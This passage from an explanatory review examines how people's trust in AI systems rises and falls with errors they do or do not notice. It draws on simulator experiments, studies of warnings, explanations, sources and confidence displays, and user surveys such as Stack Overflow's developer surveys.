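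In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured both trust and checking. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the cause. Students could accept the diagnosis at once or first click to see the relevant tank levels and flow rates. The researchers told them the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail at the beginning.

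Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen it fail early looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, while the others looked at 92.0%.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that each success makes people a little more careless. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first 90 minutes, but checking did not decline significantly. Five students accepted the wrong diagnosis when it followed 20 correct ones, compared with six when it followed 5. Two hours may be too short for complacency to develop, especially in people who have just been told to check everything.

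Some students opened the readings without taking in what they showed. Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings, but the other five had opened all of them. Four of these five could not correctly say afterwards what they had looked at, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Anyone who relies on a log of clicks or visited web pages can therefore overestimate how much people verify.

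### The loop between trust and checking

People who trust a system check it less, so they miss more of its errors, which can keep them trusting it.

A simple version of the loop leads to complete trust in almost any AI. Suppose a user finds errors only by checking and counts every unchecked answer as correct. She checks less as her trust rises, from 20% of answers at a trust of 0.80 to 10% at 0.90. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, then at 0.80 she finds errors in 8% of all answers. The AI seems to be right 92% of the time, so her trust rises. At 0.92 she checks 8% of answers and finds errors in about 3% of all answers, so her trust rises again. If she weighs successes and failures equally, this continues until she trusts the AI fully and stops checking.

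Giving failures more weight can keep her trust from rising to the maximum, but only if the AI is inaccurate enough. With the fourfold weight from the earlier examples, her trust in the 60% accurate AI would settle at 0.50, but her trust in an 80% accurate one would still reach the maximum. The random checks described earlier would also let her escape excessive trust.

Researchers have measured each part of the loop separately. Yazan and colleagues found that people's existing trust in chatbots was linked to whether they checked. They did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as general caution, could explain both the distrust and the checking. The clearest evidence that less checking means more missed errors comes from Sanchez's driving simulator, where people missed most errors of the kind they had learned not to expect. Jones and colleagues showed that an AI can keep its influence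 when its errors stay hidden, though they tested this over only five conversations.

No experiment described here has followed the whole loop in the same people. Reichenbach and colleagues came closest, but in their simulator a wrong repair left the alarm on, so students soon learned of any mistake they had accepted. The mistakes therefore could not go unnoticed long enough to preserve the students' trust.

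A decline in the user's own skill may also be part of the loop. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI. They did 21% better on average during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. If other skills decline in the same way, people who depend on an AI will become less likely to notice its errors even when they check for them.

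### What happens when someone finds an error late

The Beta model predicts that trust built on hidden errors will collapse when the user discovers one, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a user starts with trust of 0.80 (a = 8, b = 2) and reads 100 answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time. She misses all 20 errors and counts every answer as a success. Then she discovers either one error or, after rechecking her old work, all 20.

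| | Failures weighted equally | Failures weighted four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After finding one error | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| After finding all 20 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

One late error hardly lowers the user's trust, because 99 apparent successes outweigh it. Her trust falls steeply only if the discovery changes what she believes about the past. With equal weights, that steep fall corrects her trust to exactly the AI's true accuracy. She might also lower her trust without rechecking anything, because she wonders how many other errors she has missed.

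In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a first failure after 20 correct diagnoses lowered trust sharply, to slightly below its starting level. The drop was larger than the Beta model would predict for someone with a long record in mind, and it fits the models that give most weight to recent events and surprise. But *When Algorithms Err* and Kahr and colleagues found that late errors reduced reliance less than early ones. In all these experiments, the outputs before the failure were correct. An abrupt fall in trust is plausible when people learn that a system they trusted has been misleading them for weeks, but this is untested.

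Discovering an error can also make an unchanged AI seem to get worse. If a user of an 80% accurate AI becomes more careful and notices half of its errors instead of a tenth, she will see 10 errors in every 100 answers instead of 2. She may conclude that a recent update made the AI worse.

Users may stay more careful even after their trust recovers. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost after an early failure, but their checking stayed at nearly 100% throughout.

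## Whether warnings, confidence displays and sources keep reliance calibrated

Developers try to help users catch errors by adding aids to the AI's answers, such as warnings, explanations, confidence figures or links to sources. An aid improves reliance only if it makes users reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones to the same extent. An aid that makes users doubt or believe every answer doesn't do this.

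How many lost right answers are too many depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that on two-choice questions, an aid lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by w percentage points and the acceptance of right answers by r points. If the AI is right with probability p, the aid improves decisions when

(1 − p) × w > p × r

If the AI is right half of the time, w only has to be larger than r. If it is right 80% of the time, w has to be more than four times r, and at 95%, more than 19 times r. Most of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong about half of the time, because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study. This makes aids that make users more cautious overall look more useful than they would be with an accurate AI. The inequality also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm, w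 would only have to be more than 0.4 times r with the 80% accurate AI.

### General warnings

ChatGPT shows users a standing warning that it can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and they could change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for students who did not see it.

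The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The students also gave the advice little weight, 0.15 compared with a typical average of 0.30, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither right nor wrong. The trial therefore measured how much people rely on AI, and can't show whether a warning helps them tell good advice from bad.

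Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words marked in red or pink. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

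With plain advice, people who had disagreed with the AI about a logic question switched to its answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. The figures were 71% and 44% with the reminder, 52% and 38% with marked words, and 58% and 37% when the answer was left out. Marking words and leaving out the answer significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Both also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, but not significantly. If those drops were real, marking words would do more harm than good with any AI that is right more than about 56% of the time, and leaving out the answer would do so above about 70%. The true thresholds would be lower, because someone who rejects wrong advice on a five-option question may well keep another wrong answer.

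Only the reminder improved both figures. This is surprising, because the same reminder appeared under every answer, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. It may have worked by making people think again, which can help with a logic puzzle, where everything they need is on the page. It made no such difference for the jars, where many of the beans were hidden. The result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the acceptance of good and bad advice in 12 tests, and only this one was significant (p = 0.04). Final scores on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

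For the jars, leaving out the answer showed the usual trade-off most clearly. People moved towards bad advice less often (57% of the time instead of 85%), but they also moved towards good advice less often (67% instead of 91%). They spent far longer on the advice, perhaps because they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

Blanchard and colleagues' review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids it compared, although such warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

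### Explanations

Explanations given after an error can sometimes restore trust. An explanation that comes with an answer should help the user judge whether the answer is right, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI got four of them wrong. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they never learned the right answers.

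The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. They show how many of 100 questions people would get right if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and people still accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates in the first two columns.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct out of 100, AI 50% right | Correct out of 100, AI 90% right |
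|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5 | 74.2 |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw nothing else because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. They also satisfied people's curiosity too early. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it came with one.

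People do better with sources than with explanations when the AI is wrong half of the time, but they do better with explanations when it is right 90% of the time, because most of the answers they are persuaded to accept are right. This supports following an accurate AI more often, which people can do without explanations. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% accurate AI would get 90 out of 100 right. People might also treat a more accurate AI differently, so the last column is only a rough guide.

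*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

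| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations persuaded people to accept answers whether or not they were right. Their figures support this only in part. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and they judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. People who saw the summary also accepted fewer wrong answers and judged more answers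 correctly than people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points is about what chance would typically produce.

Even so, it makes sense for a chatbot to show an argument against its own answer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who questioned a wrong answer heard only a defence of it, and some gave in. A counterargument would give such people a reason to keep doubting the answer.

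Participants were poor judges of which explanations were informative. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it could not have shown how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

### Sources and contradictions

Source links worked better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6. The effect differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), as it should for a useful aid. Still, people who had the links accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

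Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them and 20% for those who had no links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so opening one helped less than might be expected. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people clicking more.

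Links can also affect people who don't open them. Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Rejecting unsourced answers works only if a chatbot gives links mainly when it is right, so it would stop working if every answer had links. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT itself, and some of the links they received did not open or led to nothing relevant.

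When an answer was wrong, adding an explanation nearly cancelled the benefit of showing sources. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers shown with sources alone and 76.9% of those shown with sources and an explanation, almost as many as with neither. This matters because chatbots that cite sources usually explain their answers too.

An explanation sometimes reveals an error. In three of the 12 wrong explanations, the AI contradicted itself. For example, it claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of these answers, even though the explanations showed they were wrong. They accepted 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

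### Confidence

A confidence display shows users a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether users can get this information from ordinary text. The 301 participants read an AI's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and judged how likely the answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see these probabilities.

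One way to compare the models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers is to pick a right and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence reached 75% to 78%, but that of people who read the standard explanations reached only 59% to 60%. These people also tended to overestimate the AI's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

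Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". They varied these phrases independently of the models' confidence, then analysed only the cases where the two matched. In those cases, people's judgements came closer to the AI's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This suggests that a chatbot whose phrases always matched its confidence would help, but no participant used one. People who did might learn over time to take its phrases more seriously, or to ignore them.

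However, people's own answers did not improve. They followed the AI on 82% of multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time, so doubting an answer didn't help much when they had no better one.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence display has limits. Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 54 right, and it reports 65% confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 right. A user who rejected all 40 doubtful answers would avoid 14 errors but lose 26 right answers. If she is right only 60% of the time on her own, she should accept even the doubtful answers, so the display should not change any of her decisions.

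The display becomes useful if she can check answers. She would find 14 errors by checking the 40 doubtful ones, compared with an average of eight by checking 40 at random. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) also distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which answers are wrong, and cites evidence that the two are only weakly correlated for many confidence scores.

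*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on such displays. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a combination of icons and wording, while a control group saw only the answer. Everyone rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

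Before people learned whether an answer was right, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The indicator and the answer's actual correctness therefore each made a small difference of about 0.15 points. After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

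The disappearance of the effect is weak evidence against confidence displays, because people who know that an answer is wrong no longer need one. A more serious limitation of the design is that high and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so the displays could not have helped anyone tell them apart. Warren and colleagues measured how strongly people respond to a display, not whether an accurate one improves their decisions. They also collected only ratings, so it is unclear whether anyone would have watered the plant.

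The results from Warren and colleagues suggest that false confidence lowers trust later. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, much as bets fell after confident errors in the game by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated figure of 85% could lead her to check less and miss more errors.

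### Descriptions of where an AI fails

A developer who knows that an AI does badly on certain kinds of cases can tell users when they meet one. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. The simulated AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another. In the bird task, for example, it confused two species of woodpecker. One group of people worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and a note on each difficult item, saying, for example, that the AI was only 20% accurate on items of that type.

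People who saw the notes were significantly more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people who worked alone, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without notes in any of the three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues write that such descriptions improved error detection in all three tasks, but the original results are weaker. The notes led to significantly better answers than the AI without notes in only one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers.

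Such notes can work when people are able to do the task themselves. People could tell the two woodpecker species apart without help but did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and the notes gave them a reason to trust their own judgment. Their own judgment was less useful with the reviews, since people working alone were right only 56% of the time. On reviews where the AI was right only 20% of the time, they could have chosen the opposite of its answer, but their accuracy did not improve. Jones and colleagues' participants also failed to take advantage of answers that were usually wrong.

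Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people trusted the AI, even in the bird task, where the notes changed what people did with its answers. With only about 25 people per group, they could have missed moderate effects.

### Evidence for each claim

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found that their tool of the same name lowered users' trust without measurably changing their reliance. The tool splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It shows which claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer has left out. This should make checking easier than an ordinary citation does, because a citation leaves the reader to find the relevant passage and decide what it supports.

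Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one task and a version with ordinary citations for another. They had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word text that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations (p = 0.015). But they kept about the same amount of its text with either version (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, where 1 means they changed nothing). They also found PaperTrail harder to use, rating it 4.48 compared with 5.05 for the citation version.

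Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the researchers who took part became more cautious but kept relying on the model to avoid a tiring task. That may be right, but their measure of reliance counts changed words, whether or not the changes corrected anything. Someone who checked every claim, found them all supported and left the text alone would score as fully reliant, while someone who rewrote a correct paragraph in their own style would score as barely reliant. Correcting one false number might be the most valuable edit, yet it would hardly affect the score. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes.

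The tool can also make mistakes, because it uses a language model to pick out claims. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, it found 88% of the listed claims in one and 62% in the other. A user who relies on it to find unsupported statements has to judge the reliability of two systems instead of one.

### The aids compared

The table compares each aid with the same AI without it, except PaperTrail, which is compared with ordinary citations. Changes are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant or, for sources, part of a significant difference between right and wrong answers. The rows on logic questions come from Bo and colleagues, those on explanations and sources from Kim and colleagues, and the row on arguments for and against from Palod and colleagues.

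| What the user sees | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Unknown; no clear change in reliance overall | Unknown | Almost none |
| Reminder to verify (logic questions) | −12 | +5 | Little extra time |
| Uncertain words marked (logic questions) | −18* | −14 | More time; advice seems less useful |
| Reasoning without the answer (logic questions) | −19* | −8 | Most extra time |
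| Explanation | +5 | +11* | A few seconds of reading |
| Sources | −10* | +6* | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
| Explanation and sources | −1 | +13 | 15 to 33 seconds per question |
| Arguments for and against | −7 | +7 | More to read |
| Confidence phrases that match the model's confidence | Not measured; users judge answers better | Not measured; users' own answers no more accurate | A few words to read |
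| High or low confidence, unrelated to accuracy | Not measured; slight change in ratings | Not measured; slight change in ratings | Little; the figure is easy to misread |
| Note on the AI's accuracy for this type of case | Better decisions on one of six difficult groups | No significant change in accuracy on ordinary cases | One sentence to read |
| Evidence for each claim | Unknown; amount of editing unchanged | Unknown | Harder to use |

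In Jones and colleagues' study, outcome feedback lowered students' acceptance of wrong answers from a consistently wrong AI by 27 points. This drop is larger than any in the table and about as large as the one from leaving out the answer in the jar task. An aid that prompts checking can partly replace such feedback, but only if people use it. Most of Liao and Sundar's participants skipped an optional checking tool that took one click.

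All of these experiments were also short, so they don't show whether an aid keeps working. Bo and colleagues expect a constant reminder to lose its effect as people get used to it, as happens with alarms that are usually false. The risk grows as AI improves and users find fewer errors when they check. More selective warnings would reduce wasted checks, but could leave some errors unmarked. For example, if an AI made two errors in 100 answers, and warnings appeared on ten answers that included one of the errors, users who checked only those ten would find an error in one check out of ten, compared with one in 50 if they checked every answer. The other error would have no warning.

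## What surveys and studies of everyday use show

Researchers who study everyday use don't plant the AI's errors and have no list of them. They can ask users what they remember, follow them while they work, or survey thousands of them every year. These methods show how trust changes, but mostly not whether the AI was right.

### What people remember about hallucinations

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used them, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

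Ryser and colleagues conclude that people recalibrated their trust rather than lost it, but half of the users reported a loss. The survey also did not measure how often the chatbot was right for users, so it is unclear whether their trust was calibrated.

The 49% who reported unchanged trust are hard to interpret because only 68% of users remembered coming across a hallucination. Another 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. If the 49% is a share of all users, it may include people who had no hallucination to react to. In that case, the share of users who remembered a hallucination and kept the same level of trust could be anywhere from 25% of that group, if everyone else reported unchanged trust, to 72%, if no one else did. Unchanged trust can also be low trust, as with one participant who had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

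People's memories are weak evidence on whether trust falls gradually or suddenly. Some participants described a slow decline, but people who distrust a chatbot now may misremember how much they trusted it a year ago. People also can't remember errors they never noticed. One person wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

At least two participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The Beta model predicts a steep fall in trust after a late discovery when users reassess the chatbot's whole record, as this person did. Two people are very little evidence, but they didn't have to report their reactions from memory.

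Few participants described using chatbots less. More often, they adjusted to the stakes. One trusted the information completely when it was all right to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become more accurate when less depends on its answer, so this person probably adjusted their reliance rather than their trust.

Of the users, 38% said they always verified the chatbot's output, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. The 38% is probably too high, because some people who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Another participant checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, which misses plausible errors. Ryser and colleagues also cite an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

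### Trust during a writing session

Ratings taken during use depend less on memory. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from the language model GPT-4.1. They had up to 30 minutes and could use the model however they liked. After each exchange, they rated their trust in it and their confidence that they could do the task alone, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

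Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, rose for 15.6% and fell for 1.0% (three people). It dipped and recovered for another 5.3%, and rose and came back down for 1.7%.

Park and colleagues counted trust as "stable" unless it changed by two points or more. Average losses after errors were one point or less in both Tabatabaei and colleagues' robot study and Pareek and colleagues' image study, so a person with a typical loss in either would have counted as stable in Park and colleagues' study.

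Trust fell two or more points below its starting level for at least 19 people, and for 16 of them it recovered before the session ended. Half of the participants finished writing within 23 minutes, so these recoveries were about as quick as those in the driving simulators. The study doesn't show what caused the dips.

Trust rose mainly among people who started with less of it. This is partly an effect of the scale, because someone who starts at 6 or 7 cannot rise by two points. The scale doesn't explain why trust so rarely fell, since most people had plenty of room to drop.

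Park and colleagues suggest that people treat each fluent answer as a success because an essay has no single right answer to compare it with. If so, trust would rise as the arithmetic of hidden errors predicts. But GPT-4.1 may simply have been good at the task. Nobody checked its answers for mistakes, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

With each exchange, people's trust in the model rose by about 0.11 points and their confidence in themselves fell by about 0.12. The gap between the two therefore grew by about one point over an average session of 4.7 exchanges. If people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves, as most of Lee and Moray's operators did, their reliance could grow even though their trust hardly changed.

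The essays fit this idea. People whose self-confidence fell by two points or more used more of the model's wording than people whose self-confidence was stable. People whose trust rose did not use noticeably more of the model's wording than people whose trust was stable. The cause could also run the other way, if copying from the model made people doubt their own ability.

### Drivers and uncertain earnings

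*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a scheduling tool with gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool recommended working hours and estimated what drivers would earn, using past earnings in their city. Drivers could judge the advice by their day's pay, a check that people rarely have when they get advice on an essay. Of the 51 drivers who began, 33 completed all seven days of use.

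The tool's errors occurred naturally, because earnings vary with demand. Drivers felt they had earned about as much as the estimate on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%.

Drivers trusted the tool more on days when their earnings at least matched the estimate. On the first day, the difference in Chen and colleagues' statistical model was about 0.42 points on a five-point scale. It shrank by 0.12 points a day, disappearing between the fourth and fifth days. This agrees with the laboratory finding that an early error lowers trust more than a late one. Three of the seven drivers interviewed also said their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool later.

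Another possible reason the difference shrank is that drivers who reacted badly to wrong estimates dropped out, leaving the more tolerant ones by the fifth day. A poor day's pay might also have put people in a mood to rate everything lower.

After a day when earnings at least matched the estimate, drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their reliance on the tool. Their trust ratings did not significantly predict whether they did so. But Chen and colleagues also counted drivers who did not complete the next day's survey as relying less on the tool, even if they were only tired of surveys.

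Lower trust did not always mean lower reliance across the four versions of the tool. The version that gave a range of earnings in cautious wording had the lowest average trust, at 2.77 out of 5, yet drivers relied on it significantly more than on the basic version, which gave single figures. Chen and colleagues note that some users of the basic version may have dropped out instead of reporting low trust. Those who dropped out would not have seen any later estimates that were right, which could have kept their trust from recovering.

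### Developers' trust and use

Yearly surveys cover far more people and a longer period. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) that 43% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools. A year later, only 33% did, although more developers were using the tools (Stack Overflow, 2025). The table adds figures from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and its newest survey (2026).

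| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Have a favourable view of them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

A change in who answered may explain much of the fall in trust in AI to what Stack Overflow (2025), in its press release, described as an all-time low. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about trust, almost exactly the number who said they used AI tools. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, nearly as many as answered the question about use. The 2025 figures therefore seem to include people who did not use AI, unlike the 2024 figures.

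In 2025, 47.1% of respondents used AI daily, 17.7% weekly, 13.7% less often and 21.5% not at all. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted it. An estimated 23.1 of every 100 respondents were therefore daily users who trusted AI, and 5.3 were weekly users who trusted it. In total, 32.7 of every 100 respondents trusted AI, which leaves 4.3 who trusted it but used it less than weekly or not at all.

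If those 4.3 were all occasional users, 42% of AI users trusted its accuracy. If they were all non-users, 36% of AI users did. Trust among users therefore fell from 43% by 1 to 7 points, rather than by 10.

The decline in favourable views may have the same cause. In 2024 the question seems to have gone only to people who used AI tools or planned to, but in 2025 it also went to the 16% who did neither. If none of that 16% had a favourable view, then 71% of the rest did, close to the 72% in 2024.

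The respondents may have changed in other ways too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they are volunteers recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list. Developers who trust AI most may have stopped visiting the site because they ask a chatbot instead. They would then be less likely to see the survey, and measured trust would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The number of respondents dropped from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Trust also varies by country, from 22% in Germany to 56% in India in 2025, so a different mix of countries would change the overall figure.

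In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the question. It now asks when people trust AI output at work:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow's surveys do not show that trust in AI rebounded in 2026, because the 2025 and 2026 questions measure different things. Stack Overflow adds up every answer that includes some trust and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. But someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily say in 2026 that they trust it when they can verify the output. That answer expresses hardly any trust in the usual sense, because a person who can easily check an output is barely vulnerable to its errors.

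### Use without trust

Even in 2025, about half of the daily users did not say that they trusted AI's accuracy. One explanation is that a tool can be useful despite its errors if users can find them quickly. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code, and 6 minutes to get a draft from an AI and test it. If the draft fails, she writes the code herself. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, she spends 18 minutes on average (6 + 0.4 × 30). She saves time on average as long as the AI is right more than 20% of the time, so she can distrust it and still sensibly use it every day.

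The calculation depends on the test revealing the error. If it doesn't, the developer saves even more time and ends up with faulty code.

Developers see many errors. In the 2025 survey, 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right but not quite, and 45% said debugging AI-written code took more time. Yet 69% of those who used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, said the agents had made them more productive. These findings are consistent if most of the errors are easy to fix.

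Developers may also have learned which tasks they can rely on AI for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They seem to prefer using AI where they can recognise a mistake and where a mistake does less harm. This looks like appropriate reliance, but the survey has no data on whether they accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

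Pressure to adopt AI could also increase use without increasing trust. Stack Overflow writes that everybody is being asked to get on board with AI or be left behind. The trust figures do not separate developers who chose to use these tools from those whose employers expected them to, so the size of this effect is unknown.

People's stated preferences are a poor guide to how they check AI's answers. In a 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. But when Kim and colleagues gave people links to sources, many never opened one.

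The link between use and trust does not show which causes which. Daily users may trust AI more because they have seen it work, or they may use it daily because they already trusted it. AI may also be better suited to their work. Someone who stopped using an AI tool after a bad experience would appear in the survey as a distrustful non-user, even if the tool had since improved.

None of these studies can show that errors caused a change in trust or use, because none assigned errors to some people and not to others. Chen and colleagues assigned drivers to different versions of the tool, but whose estimates were wrong depended on chance and demand. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing what people report with their chat logs. That would help, but researchers would also need to establish which answers were wrong and which errors the user had noticed.

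### Invented citations in court

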